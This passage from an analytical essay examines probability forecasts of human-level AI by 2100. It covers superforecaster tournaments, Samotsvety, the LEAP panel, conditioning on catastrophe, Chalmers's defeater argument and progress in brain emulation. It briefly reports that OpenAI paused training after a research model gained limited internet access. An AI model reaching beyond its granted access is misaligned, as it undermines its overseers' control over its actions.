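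The teams also relied on other people's forecasts, including those on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, the 2022 survey of AI researchers, and the estimates of two analysts, Ajeya Cotra and Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky had put the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at about two in three. One team suggested deferring somewhat to people who had studied the subject, unless there were strong arguments against them. The tournament's 75 per cent is therefore not independent of the survey figures, which makes their agreement weaker evidence.

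### The same people, asked directly

In a follow-up survey between November 2022 and February 2023, the institute asked the participants about AGI without mentioning Bostrom's opinion. It defined AGI as cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation driven by AI. The 78 superforecasters who replied gave a median chance of 13 per cent of AGI by 2070.

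| Group | Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 (tournament) | AGI by 2070 (follow-up) | 15% growth by 2070 (follow-up) | 15% growth by 2100 (follow-up) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 21% | 13% | 3.8% | 3% |
| All experts | 45.5% | 25% | 16% | 10% |
| AI experts | 46% | 20% | 15% | 5% |

Every group thought AGI by 2070 was less likely than Bostrom affirming by 2050 that AGI exists. A straight line between the superforecasters' tournament figures for 2050 and 2100 gives a chance of about 42 per cent by 2070, more than three times the figure they gave when asked directly about AGI by that year.

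The questions and survey conditions differed, which explains some of this gap. Full substitution for human labour is a demanding target, and Bostrom might accept a less capable system as AGI. At most 31 of the 78 superforecasters had answered the Bostrom question, and they may have been those most interested in AGI. The follow-up survey also offered no rewards or discussion.

None of that explains the two columns on growth, which come from the same people answering two questions in a single survey. Both questions were about the chance of a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15 per cent, one by 2070 and the other by 2100. If each person's answers are consistent, the median for 2100 can't be lower than the median for 2070, yet it was lower in all three groups. The 2070 question was worded with the label "transformative AI", while the 2100 question gave only the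 growth figure, and the label may have raised the 2070 figures.

Participants did not treat AGI consistently either. About 38 per cent of the superforecasters agreed that AGI would arise within fifty years, but only about 26 per cent had given it a chance of at least 50 per cent by 2070. Among the experts, 61 per cent agreed and 36 per cent had given it at least that chance.

The 75 per cent figure for 2100 is hard to reconcile with the 13 per cent figure for 2070. If both described the same event, the chance of AGI would have to rise from an average of 0.3 per cent a year before 2070 to about 4 per cent a year between 2070 and 2100, and the teams' summaries give no reason for such a jump. More probably, the superforecasters would have given much less than 75 per cent for 2100 if the institute had used the stricter definition, or many of them had no settled view and reacted to the wording.

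The 75 per cent forecast followed months of discussion, which is a reason to prefer it. But the 13 per cent forecast came from more than twice as many people, who were forecasting AI itself rather than a philosopher's verdict on it. Superforecasters had also underestimated short-term AI progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that they had given an average chance of only 9.7 per cent to the results that AI systems later achieved on four benchmarks.

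### Samotsvety's eleven forecasters

Samotsvety started as a team of three on a forecasting platform and then invited others, mostly people with very strong records on similar sites. In 2022, eleven of its members estimated the chance of transformative AI by 2100, assuming no catastrophe came first. Their estimates ranged from 45 to 99.5 per cent, with a combined figure of 81 per cent. The combined figure was 86 per cent for the five who had not been closely involved in effective altruism before they joined, so the movement's influence doesn't seem to explain the high result.

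To combine the answers, the group dropped the highest and lowest, converted the rest to odds, and took the geometric mean. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 80 per cent gives odds of 0.8/0.2, or 4. The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product.

Take five invented forecasts of 45, 70, 80, 90 and 99.5 per cent. Without the extremes, 70, 80 and 90 remain, with odds of 2.33, 4 and 9. Their product is 84, the cube root of 84 is about 4.38, and odds of 4.38 correspond to a probability of 4.38/5.38, or 81 per cent. Other methods give different results for the same five people:

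| Method | Combined forecast |
|---|---|
| Ordinary average of all five percentages | 77% |
| Geometric mean of all five odds | 87% |
| Drop the extremes, then take the geometric mean of the odds | 81% |

Odds magnify differences between probabilities near 0 and 100 per cent. Going from 99 to 99.5 per cent roughly doubles the odds, as does going from 50 to 67 per cent. The method therefore gives confident people more weight than an ordinary average would. One person at 99.5 per cent, with odds of 199 to 1, can raise the whole group's estimate, although dropping the most extreme forecasts limits this effect.

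None of the eleven Samotsvety forecasters was a sceptic, so no method of averaging their answers could represent that view. The least confident of them thought transformative AI almost as likely as not. Perhaps good forecasters conclude this when they look into the question. But the group's members had chosen whom to invite, and most of them had read the same long report on AI risk and discussed it over several weekly meetings, so their answers amount to fewer than eleven independent opinions. They published no reasons with the figures.

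The group's forecast for AGI by 2100 was lower without the condition about catastrophe. In January 2023 the group gave 81 per cent again, but Hadshar notes that this forecast was for a system that could pass a demanding Turing test against a person in the top 5 per cent who can consult experts.

### The LEAP panel

LEAP is far larger. At its launch in 2025, the panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy, as well as 60 superforecasters. The experts' professions made little difference to their forecasts in the first three rounds of questions. Of 408 comparisons between expert groups, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, compared with about 20 expected by chance.

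According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster and the median expert both gave an 80 per cent chance of AGI before 2100 when asked in the eighth round. Assuming AGI arrives this century, the superforecasters' median year was 2047 and the experts' was 2050.

The experts' overall forecast was a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065, with another 20 percentage points between then and 2100 and the last 20 after 2100. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2065, a panellist who held this forecast should lower her chance of AGI this century from 80 per cent to 50 per cent, because half of the remaining probability falls before 2100.

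| If AGI has not arrived by the end of | Her chance that it arrives before 2100 |
|---|---|
| 2039 | 75% |
| 2050 | 67% |
| 2065 | 50% |

Her confidence that human-level AI will arrive this century therefore depends a good deal on what happens in the first half. If it hasn't arrived by mid-century, she should be less confident, and the size of the drop can be calculated from the probabilities she has already given.

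Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AGI a chance of about 20 per cent by 2050, while those on LEAP gave it 40 per cent by 2047, although the two exercises asked about different events and used different people. The figure for 2100 rose only from 75 to 80 per cent. This makes sense if forecasters learned a lot from the progress of those four years about when AGI might come, but little about what could prevent it. Another explanation is that people simply write "about 80 per cent" when they mean "very probably", and the follow-up survey of 2022 is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

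### Who decides that AGI exists

Because there is no agreed test for AGI, the tournament relied on Bostrom's opinion, and LEAP relies on its panellists' vote. Neither asked for the probability of AGI itself.

In an earlier LEAP question, from 2025, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by 2030, and asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario as the best match for reality. The average expert answered 23 per cent for rapid progress. The institute reported this as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress, although the question had asked about panellists' choices rather than the probability of each scenario.

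Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, objected that a share of votes is not a probability. A candidate predicted to get 55 per cent of the vote may have an 80 per cent chance of winning. Similarly, if a volcano has a 51 per cent chance of erupting by 2050, nearly all volcanologists will say afterwards that it erupted, or nearly none will. A forecaster asked for the most likely share who will say it erupted should therefore answer 100 per cent, even though she thinks an eruption is only slightly more likely than not.

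One of the report's authors defended the approach as "intersubjective resolution", which uses a group's judgement in place of the fact. This lets the institute score and reward forecasts it could not otherwise check. By early December 2025, however, the institute had corrected the report, which now states that the average expert expects 23 per cent of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

Bouchard also complained that even the slowest scenario on offer was ambitious. It included household robots that can load a dishwasher and AI that handles about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an expert eight hours. With no option for stagnation, panellists might have counted faster progress as "slow". The author replied that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true. Bouchard cited another of the institute's surveys to show how much wording can affect answers. When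 people gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5 per cent. When they gave it as one in some number, with the odds of events such as a lightning strike as examples, the median was 1 in 15 million.

The 2026 question on AGI avoids the confusion between votes and probabilities, because it asks how likely a majority is to agree. It still mixes a forecast about AI with a forecast about the panel:

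P(majority agrees) = P(AGI) × P(majority agrees, given AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(majority agrees, given no AGI)

Suppose a panellist is 85 per cent confident of AGI by 2100. She thinks a majority of the judges would recognise AGI with a probability of 92 per cent if it existed, and would wrongly announce it with a probability of 10 per cent if it did not. She should put the probability of an announcement at 0.85 × 0.92 + 0.15 × 0.10, or about 80 per cent. A colleague who is only 75 per cent confident of AGI, but thinks the judges would more readily announce it (98 and 25 per cent), should also answer about 80 per cent. Under plausible assumptions about the judges, a forecaster's credence in AGI could therefore be several points higher or lower than the headline figure.

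For distant dates, it is even less certain who would judge. The institute has planned LEAP's rounds only through 2028, so a panellist who thinks about 2090 has to imagine a successor. Bostrom was born in 1973 and would probably not live to judge an AGI built in the 2090s. Anyone who took the tournament's question literally had a reason to give a lower probability for 2100, and one team listed the difficulty of convincing Bostrom among the obstacles.

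### The other 20 per cent

A "no" on LEAP's question could mean that AGI arrives late or never arrives, whether or not a catastrophe is the cause. It could also mean that AGI exists but most panellists refuse to call it AGI.

Catastrophe probably accounts for only a small part of the doubt that AGI will be built. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports expert forecasts of disasters that kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Assuming rapid AI progress up to 2030, the median expert put the chance of such a disaster by 2100 at 15 per cent from any cause and 10 per cent from AI, which leaves very roughly 5 points for other causes. Some of those disasters would come after AGI, and a world that had lost a tenth of its people might still build it. However, a ban or a long war could stop research while killing far fewer people.

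The remaining 20 per cent can include the chance that AGI arrives after 2100. Suppose a panellist thinks that AGI has the same chance of arriving each year, about 2.2 per cent. Her probability reaches 26 per cent by 2039, 42 per cent by 2050, 58 per cent by 2065 and 80 per cent by 2100, which is close to the panel's medians. She is practically certain that AGI will arrive eventually. Another panellist might be 80 per cent sure that AGI is possible, and sure that it will arrive by 2100 if it is. Both answer 80 per cent to LEAP's question, but the second also puts the chance of AGI ever arriving at 80 per cent.

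## What the condition of no catastrophe does to the probability

LEAP's 80 per cent and Samotsvety's 81 per cent cover different sets of futures. LEAP's panellists estimated the chance of AGI by 2100, allowing for the possibility of wars and bans. Samotsvety's members excluded every future in which a catastrophe comes before transformative AI. Someone who thought nuclear war likely could therefore accept Samotsvety's figure and reject LEAP's.

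### The conditions in use

Respondents to the surveys of AI researchers must assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". In 2011 Anders Sandberg and Bostrom gave 35 people at a conference a narrower condition, "Assuming no global catastrophe halts progress" (quoted by Müller and Bostrom). Under that wording, respondents still have to account for the chance of a slump in research funding, or of a catastrophe that leaves the laboratories running.

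Samotsvety's condition, "barring pre-TAI catastrophe", excludes any scenario in which a catastrophe comes before transformative AI (TAI), whether or not the catastrophe stops research. Chalmers's condition, "absent defeaters", is broader because it also excludes scenarios in which people decide not to build the technology.

Metaculus uses the word "conditional" differently. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025) lists Metaculus' "Conditional date of Artificial General Intelligence" among other AGI forecasts without giving the condition. In Metaculus' *Date of Artificial General Intelligence*, the condition is whether three AI laboratories would constrain capabilities before 2026, not the absence of catastrophe. Forecasters gave one date if the laboratories did so and another if they did not, and Metaculus annulled the first when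 the deadline passed without such constraints. A pair of forecasts like this shows how much forecasters think one event matters, but not the chance of AGI in a world without disasters.

### From a conditional forecast to an overall one

Let A be the arrival of human-level AI by 2100, and C a catastrophe that comes before it. The vertical bar means "given". Then

P(A) = P(A | no C) × P(no C) + P(A | C) × P(C)

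If a catastrophe would rule out human-level AI for the rest of the century, P(A | C) is zero and the last term disappears. Rearranging what remains gives the chance of catastrophe that a pair of forecasts implies:

P(C) = 1 − P(A) / P(A | no C)

In 2022 Samotsvety's eleven forecasters gave an 81 per cent chance of transformative AI assuming no catastrophe, and a 73 per cent chance of AGI by 2100 without that assumption. Dividing 0.73 by 0.81 gives 0.90, which implies a 10 per cent chance that catastrophe comes first. The five forecasters from outside effective altruism gave 86 and 77 per cent, which also implies about 10 per cent.

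This calculation is unsound because the two figures concern different events. The 73 per cent was for AI that changes the world as profoundly as cheap machines that could replace all human labour would. That is arguably a bigger change than the Industrial Revolution, the benchmark for transformative AI, which may explain part of the gap between the figures. If the members would have given transformative AI a 77 per cent chance without the condition, the implied chance of catastrophe would fall to 5 per cent. The calculation could also understate the chance of catastrophe. If the survivors of a catastrophe still had a 30 per cent chance of building AI by 2100, the original figures would imply a 16 per cent chance of catastrophe.

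By January 2023 the gap had closed. The group's eight forecasts for its Turing-test version of AGI averaged 81 per cent, with no condition attached. Samotsvety (2023) attributed the rise from 73 per cent to further thought, closer attention to how progress might go year by year, and time spent with the newest systems. Together with a new definition of AGI, these changes raised the forecast within a few months by as much as the possibility of catastrophe was supposed to lower it.

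The individual answers from 2023 are more useful here than the average:

| Forecaster | AGI by 2050 | AGI by 2100 | Year the chance reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 75% | 78% | None |
| F6 | 65% | 80% | None |
| F8 | 50% | 70% | 2200 |
| F9 | 44% | 67% | 2250 |

F1 and F6 put the chance that AGI ever arrives at only 80 to 90 per cent, and both gave catastrophe as the reason. If they assumed no catastrophe, their estimates would presumably be close to 100 per cent. F8 and F9 are less confident that AGI will arrive this century but more confident that it will arrive eventually, so their doubt is mostly about when. The group's average year for reaching a 90 per cent chance of AGI, 2164, leaves out F1 and F6, much as Müller and Bostrom's median left out the people who ticked "never".

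Metaculus forecasters have allowed far less for catastrophe. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) does not assume that catastrophe is avoided, yet when the median forecast was April 2030, its 1,499 forecasters gave only a 1.7 per cent probability to dates after 2199. That 1.7 per cent has to cover human extinction, permanent bans and the possibility that general AI is impossible. The figure is hard to trust because Metaculus cannot penalise forecasters after human extinction, so they lose nothing by ignoring that risk.

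### Chalmers's defeaters and the charge of triviality

Chalmers (2010) argues in *The Singularity* that human-level AI will exist within centuries unless a "defeater" prevents it, and that far more intelligent systems will follow. He calls disasters and shortages of resources "situational" defeaters. A nuclear war, for example, could destroy the necessary industry. He calls disinclination and prevention "motivational" defeaters. People could lose the wish to build such systems, or governments could stop them by legal, financial or military means.

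An obvious objection is that the claim "AI will arrive unless something stops it" is uninformative. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument and wrote about it for IEET, an institute concerned with the ethics of new technology. He took the condition to mean "absent anything that may get in the way". On that reading the claim could never be false, because any failure of AI to appear would show that something had got in the way.

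Chalmers's definition is narrower. A defeater prevents people (or machines) from using a capacity to create intelligent systems, so it presupposes that they have the capacity. A claim that a pianist will play a certain sonata tonight unless she falls ill or changes her mind is false if she sits down, healthy and willing, and can't play it. Chalmers would likewise be wrong if a peaceful and prosperous civilisation tried for several centuries to build human-level AI and failed.

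The definition therefore answers the charge of triviality, but it also limits the conclusion, as an exchange with the philosopher Jesse Prinz shows. Prinz argued that if superintelligence is likely, we probably already live in a simulation run by superintelligent beings, who would destroy us before we became a threat to them. He added that we might destroy ourselves through disease, environmental damage or weapons. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers doubted the simulation argument because most simulations would probably run unobserved. He answered the point about self-destruction with "Perhaps so, perhaps not", and was content to keep the limited conclusion. Someone who is sure that humanity will destroy itself by 2050 can therefore accept everything Chalmers concludes. Chalmers's own credence in human-level AI before 2100, which he gave without mentioning defeaters, was only "somewhere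 over one-half".

### Hard cases

When an event breaks the condition, the forecast no longer applies, so the absence of human-level AI doesn't count against it. The table labels these cases "excluded" and uses "miss" for cases where the condition holds but human-level AI doesn't arrive. The forecasts' wordings don't settle which label some cases should get.

| What happens before 2100 | No major disruption to science (surveys) | No prior catastrophe (Samotsvety) | No defeaters (Chalmers) |
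|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war destroys industry | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| A permanent treaty bans advanced AI | Unclear | Miss | Excluded |
| A depression starves research for decades | Probably excluded | Miss, unless it counts as a catastrophe | Probably excluded |
| Researchers and funders lose interest | Miss | Miss | Excluded |
| Energy or chips run short for decades | Unclear | Miss | Probably excluded |
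| AI needs more energy than people can ever supply | Miss | Miss | Borderline |
| Well-funded researchers keep trying and fail | Miss | Miss | Miss |

It is unclear whether the treaty would count as a major disruption under the surveys' condition, because it would disrupt only one field of science. A respondent who works in that field might well say it counts, while a biologist might not notice it.

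Shortages are the weak point in Chalmers's scheme. He concedes that the line is blurry between circumstances that stop people from using a capacity and circumstances in which they never had it, and that a lack of resources could fall on either side. If war cuts off the supply of chips, people still know how to build the system. If the system needs more electricity than the planet can generate, it is odd to say that they have the capacity to build it. Chalmers thinks the blurriness matters little for his purposes, and he may be right for a claim about what will happen within centuries. It matters more for a numerical forecast, because reclassifying a case changes the probability.

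A forecaster might think there is a 75 per cent chance that human-level AI will exist by 2100, a 5 per cent chance that a catastrophe will have prevented it, 6 per cent that a ban will have, 2 per cent that interest or money will have run out, and 12 per cent that it will have proved too hard so far. Her overall forecast is 75 per cent. Samotsvety's condition excludes the catastrophe cases, which raises her answer to 79 per cent (75 out of 95). Chalmers's also excludes bans and the loss of interest or money, which raises it to 86 per cent (75 out of 87). Without any change in her beliefs, her answers cover most of the 75 to 90 per cent range that panels and forecasting groups report.

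### When the condition and the outcome affect each other

It is tempting to turn a conditional forecast into an overall one by multiplying it by the chance of avoiding catastrophe. That works only if the catastrophe would stop AI altogether, and war, as teams in the 2022 tournament noted, might speed it up instead. If the chance of AI is 80 per cent without a great war, and such a war has a 20 per cent chance of happening, the overall figure depends on what war does:

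| Chance of AI if war comes | Overall chance of AI |
|---|---|
| 0% | 64% |
| 40% | 72% |
| 90% | 82% |

In the last row, assuming peace lowers the forecast.

Samotsvety's members wrote that their 31 per cent chance of AGI by 2030 depended significantly on whether China would blockade or invade Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's advanced chips. They thought AGI by 2030 would be roughly 20 per cent more likely without a blockade or invasion, which would raise the chance to about 37 per cent. These figures imply that the chance of a blockade or invasion is one in six if it would rule out AGI by 2030, and higher if it would not. The effect on a forecast for 2100 would be much smaller, because other countries would have decades to build chip factories.

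AI can also affect the chance of catastrophe. F6 expected the risk to rise as people used more advanced systems, for example in the command of nuclear weapons. Progress toward human-level AI might therefore cause a catastrophe that prevents people from developing it.

Assuming that no catastrophe comes first makes human-level AI more likely than it would be if catastrophes were impossible, even when neither event influences the other. Suppose that each year human-level AI has a 2 per cent chance of arriving and a ruinous catastrophe has a 0.5 per cent chance, over 75 years. If catastrophes were impossible, the probability of AI arriving in that time would be 78 per cent. With both possible, AI comes first in 68 per cent of futures, catastrophe comes first in 17 per cent, and neither happens in 15 per cent. Removing the futures in which catastrophe comes first leaves AI arriving in 68 out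 of 83, or 82 per cent. This is four points higher than 78 per cent because the later AI would arrive, the more time there is for a catastrophe to happen first, so the condition removes more of the futures in which AI would have been late.

A forecast that combines the two events is even harder to interpret, because a low probability that neither will happen can result from confidence in AGI or from an expectation of war. In Metaculus' *Will we reach 2050 without the development of artificial general intelligence* (2024), 99 forecasters gave a 5 per cent chance of reaching 2050 with neither AGI nor a major global conflict. If the chance of no such conflict by 2050 is 50 per cent, this implies a 90 per cent chance of AGI in a world without one. If the chance of no such conflict is 10 per cent, the implied chance of AGI in that world is 50 per cent.

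### How likely is deliberate prevention?

Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely kind, but he was considering the whole path to superintelligence. Some of his examples, such as advanced machines that decline to build their successors, come too late to prevent human-level AI. He also doubted that active prevention could succeed indefinitely. The consensus among cadets and staff he spoke with at West Point was that the American government would not try to stop such research, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to develop the technology first.

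El Louadi and Ben Romdhane go further and cite "Gabor's law", which holds that everything technologically possible eventually gets done. If that were true, there would be no motivational defeaters. But it is only a maxim, and they also write that AGI's development depends on politics and social dynamics. Their better evidence is that more than 33,000 people signed a call for a moratorium in March 2023 and the industry carried on. They also cite a 2025 poll in which 46 per cent of *Live Science* readers wanted AI development halted. The respondents chose to take part, so they are a poor sample of the public, but the wish to stop is evidently not limited to a few specialists.

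OpenAI, a leading AI company, announced a two-week pause in some of its training in August 2026, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). The company reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it paused again from 20 September to 1 October, halting training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. These pauses show that a developer will interrupt valuable work after a scare, but may resume it within weeks.

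On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that developers could pass each limit by showing adequate safeguards. The plan targets superintelligence, so it would mostly take effect after AI had reached human level. It could still delay HLMI in the surveys' strict sense, because the suggested measure is how well a model predicts text, and a model might reach a limit before machines can do physical work such as wiring a house.

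Talks between governments have gone less far. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, and neither proposed to stop building AI. Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump spoke afterward of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and that China, in its account of the meeting, called for AI to stay under human control.

A temporary halt would have a limited effect on a forecast for 2100. The LEAP experts' probability of 80 per cent would fall to about 74 per cent if all progress stopped worldwide for ten years and then resumed where it had left off, and to about 63 per cent if the halt lasted thirty years. The 15 people who answered Metaculus's question about the three laboratories expected a much shorter delay. Their median date for AGI was April 2028 without constraints and May 2030 with them.

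Lasting prevention is much harder because every country able to train such systems would have to refrain from doing so for more than seventy years, through changes of government and even if it suspected a rival of cheating. Nothing companies or governments did in 2026 comes close to that. A forecaster could reasonably give lasting prevention a probability of several per cent, mainly because a serious accident might change what governments are willing to do.

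## The arguments from the brain and from evolution

Even if no war or ban stops research, human-level AI could fail to arrive because nobody works out how to build it. Two arguments support the view that somebody will. The first is based on the human brain, a physical object that already has human-level intelligence, and the second on evolution, which produced that brain without any plan. In 2010 Chalmers set out both arguments as numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

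His prediction differs from the forecasters'. He uses "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average person, which is a lower bar than the surveys' "every task". He expects it "before long", which he defines as within centuries, not by 2100.

### The emulation argument

An emulation, in Chalmers's sense, is a simulation of the brain's internal processes that is close enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. The argument runs:

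1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, we will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If we emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

A machine here is a complex system whose parts interact according to laws. Hearts and livers fit that description, and Chalmers sees nothing in biology or physics that makes the brain an exception. Dualists, who hold that the mind is not physical, are the natural opponents of the first premise, but only some of them need to object. A dualist can believe that consciousness is not physical and still accept that physical causes explain everything the brain does. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism. Dualism would defeat the argument only if nonphysical processes changed how people behave and engineers could not copy or create those processes. Chalmers finds little evidence for this, though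 he does not consider the matter "entirely settled".

He gives two reasons for the second premise. First, a computer could in principle simulate the physics of any machine to any desired accuracy. This shows at most that an emulation is possible, since simulating a brain particle by particle would take far too much computation to be practical. Second, biologists keep getting better at understanding and simulating living systems, with no apparent limit. The premise depends mainly on this second reason, because the premise is about what people will actually be able to do.

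Some critics deny that a computer could ever match human intelligence. Roger Penrose thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, and Dreyfus thought the brain does not work by applying rules to symbols. Chalmers replies that an artificial system need not be a conventional computer or follow explicit rules. If brains use unusual physics, engineers could build devices that use it too.

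John Searle and Ned Block object to the third premise, arguing that even a successful emulation of a brain might not have a mind. Searle compared such programs to a simulated rainstorm, which does not make anyone wet. Chalmers thinks the objection fails, and he also avoids it by stipulating that intelligence is measured wholly by behaviour, meaning the physical outputs that a system produces or would produce in other circumstances.

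This stipulation does not affect the forecasts, for the same reason that Maudlin's look-up table did not. A contract drafted by a simulated lawyer is a real contract, even though a simulated storm makes no real water. But the argument no longer gives any reason to think that the emulation would understand the contract or feel anything while drafting it. Someone who uses "intelligence" to mean understanding can therefore accept every premise and still deny that human-level intelligence is coming.

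A behavioural test is also demanding in one respect, because a person's behaviour includes what she would do next month after learning something new. A copy that talked like her for five minutes and then became incoherent would fail.

### How far brain emulation has got

The second premise is partly empirical, and there is far more evidence about it now than in 2010. To emulate a brain, researchers need a map of its wiring (a connectome), recordings of its cells at work, and a computer model that fits both. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) reviews all three for five animals. It uses "emulation" more strictly than Chalmers does, requiring a model to produce the right outputs through the same internal causes as the brain. It calls a model that only matches the outputs a simulation.

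| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | What models can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | Complete, in about ten individuals | Basic movement in a simulated body |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, checking under way in 2025 | Single circuits, such as the one that holds the fish steady in moving water |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete, in both sexes | Predict the brain's responses in feeding and grooming |
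| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | Run a cortex of almost ten million neurons |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain | Run 86 billion simplified neurons with guessed wiring |

The mouse cortex simulation ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, according to the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*. Schons writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that researchers at Fudan University extrapolated the human-scale model's wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron only a tenth to a fifth of the connections it should have. On 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the model took about ten hours to simulate five minutes of brain activity.

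The fruit fly is the most informative case. In September 2026 researchers published a complete map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with roughly 166,000 neurons. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date. A human brain has about 500,000 times as many neurons. Researchers at Berkeley had earlier built a model from the female fly's wiring. When they fed it simulated sugar signals, the resulting activity resembled recordings from real flies reasonably well. But they had silenced most of the virtual brain to keep it from interfering, and the model could not fly, learn or court a mate.

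In November 2026 another team connected the fly's wiring to a digital body. 许 (2026) reports in the China Science Daily newspaper article *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* that the team linked each of the 96 leg muscles to the neurons that contract it, and thousands of bristles to the neurons that sense touch. When the researchers prompted the digital fly to walk left or right, neurons running down from its brain became active in patterns like those of living flies.

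However, lifelike movement is weaker evidence than it looks. Tuthill (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, describes how he and three colleagues connected a roundworm's wiring to a model of a fly's body, then trained an artificial neural network to turn the worm's signals into leg movements. The simulated body walked very realistically, but the skill came from the trained network, since worms have no legs. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, makes a similar point about popular videos of fly brains playing computer games. The model in one of them had overlearned a single piece of music and made little use of its visual input.

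These results weaken the case that anyone is close to emulating a fly. They weaken Chalmers's conclusion less, because his definition of AI includes systems that reach human-level behaviour through training, without copying a brain.

Two gaps in the data seem more serious than any lack of computing power. Nobody has recorded the activity of more than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once with every signal resolved, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect recordings of larger brains to remain partial for the foreseeable future. Researchers would therefore have to infer what a neuron does from its shape, connections and chemistry, which they can't yet do. They also don't know which details matter, and hormones, non-neuronal cells and individual proteins might all be necessary.

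The other gap is learning, since most models keep the strength of each connection fixed. The essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026) argues that a human emulation frozen in this way might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not form new memories, so it could hardly do a job. To model learning, researchers need to know how connections change over hours and days, but the methods that show single connections destroy the tissue, so researchers can observe each sample only once.

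In his reply to critics, Chalmers suggested that brute-force copying could produce human-level AI without much theoretical understanding. The roundworm is a difficult case for that view, because scientists have had its wiring map since 1986 but still have not faithfully emulated its 300 neurons. Schons answers that the worm is unusually hard to record because it twists as it crawls. The best recordings cover about half its neurons when it is held still and less than a third when it moves freely. If he is right, the failure comes from missing data rather than a deeper barrier, but it also shows that a wiring map is far from enough.

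### What a human emulation would cost

The cost of mapping has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm connectome to about $100 per neuron in recent projects on small animals. At that price, mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. Schons expects automation to cut the cost of the first human map to about $100 billion, at current prices for microscopes and storage. The 2026 essay gives a similar figure for scanning with electron microscopes, and perhaps $4 billion for a newer technique that swells the tissue so that ordinary microscopes can resolve it.

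Estimates in this field change fast. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that checking a map of a mouse brain by hand would cost $7 billion to $21 billion, and that the whole project could take 17 years. Schons now thinks a mouse map could be made in about five years for $100 million, mainly because software can do most of the checking.

He guesses that a working human emulation would cost tens of billions of dollars and arrive in the late 2040s, provided researchers first succeed with an animal such as the fly. He adds that the cost could easily be ten times higher and the date 20 to 50 years later, which at the late end is close to 2100. Chalmers was more cautious in 2012. He expected good simulations of individual cells and their connections by the end of this century, and allowed another century for the remaining structure of the brain and a third for the body and its surroundings.

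The evidence supports the second premise as Chalmers worded it, which allows centuries for emulation. Researchers have found obstacles, namely cost, missing data and gaps in knowledge, but nothing that rules emulation out. The premise is much weaker as support for a forecast about 2100.

Even a successful emulation might not satisfy the forecasters' definitions. Schons thinks a human-scale model would need about 20,000 GPUs. If each rented for two dollars an hour, one emulated worker would cost $40,000 an hour. The emulation would be AI by Chalmers's definition, but would cost far too much to meet LEAP's or the surveys' definitions.

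Hardly anyone now expects emulation to come first. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work on it directly, and the 2026 essay predicts that AGI will arrive sooner by other means. The emulation argument still holds, since it needs only one route to be open. If every other approach stalled, people could still copy the brain, the one system known to work.

### The evolutionary argument

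Chalmers's second argument starts from the fact that evolution produced human-level intelligence. If evolution could do that, he argues, then we can produce AI before long, and we will unless something prevents it. Human engineers have foresight, which evolution lacked, so they should need much less time. The roboticist Hans Moravec drew a comparison with flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people built aeroplanes.

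A critic might say that evolution needed divine help or a history too complex to repeat. Chalmers suggested making such doubts explicit by adding to the first premise that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously". Anyone who thinks it took a miracle or extraordinary luck then has to reject that premise.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, divide the second premise into two steps. The first is that if evolution produced human intelligence on Earth, doing so was not extremely hard for evolution. The second is that what was not extremely hard for evolution is not extremely hard for engineers.

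There are good reasons to believe the second step. Engineers have electricity, so they don't need to reinvent the chemistry that powers a cell. They can select directly for intelligence, whereas natural selection often works against it because a bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature. They can also stop repeating mistakes that have always been fatal. But evolution had vast numbers of animals and hundreds of millions of years, and simulating all of that would take far more computing power than anyone has.

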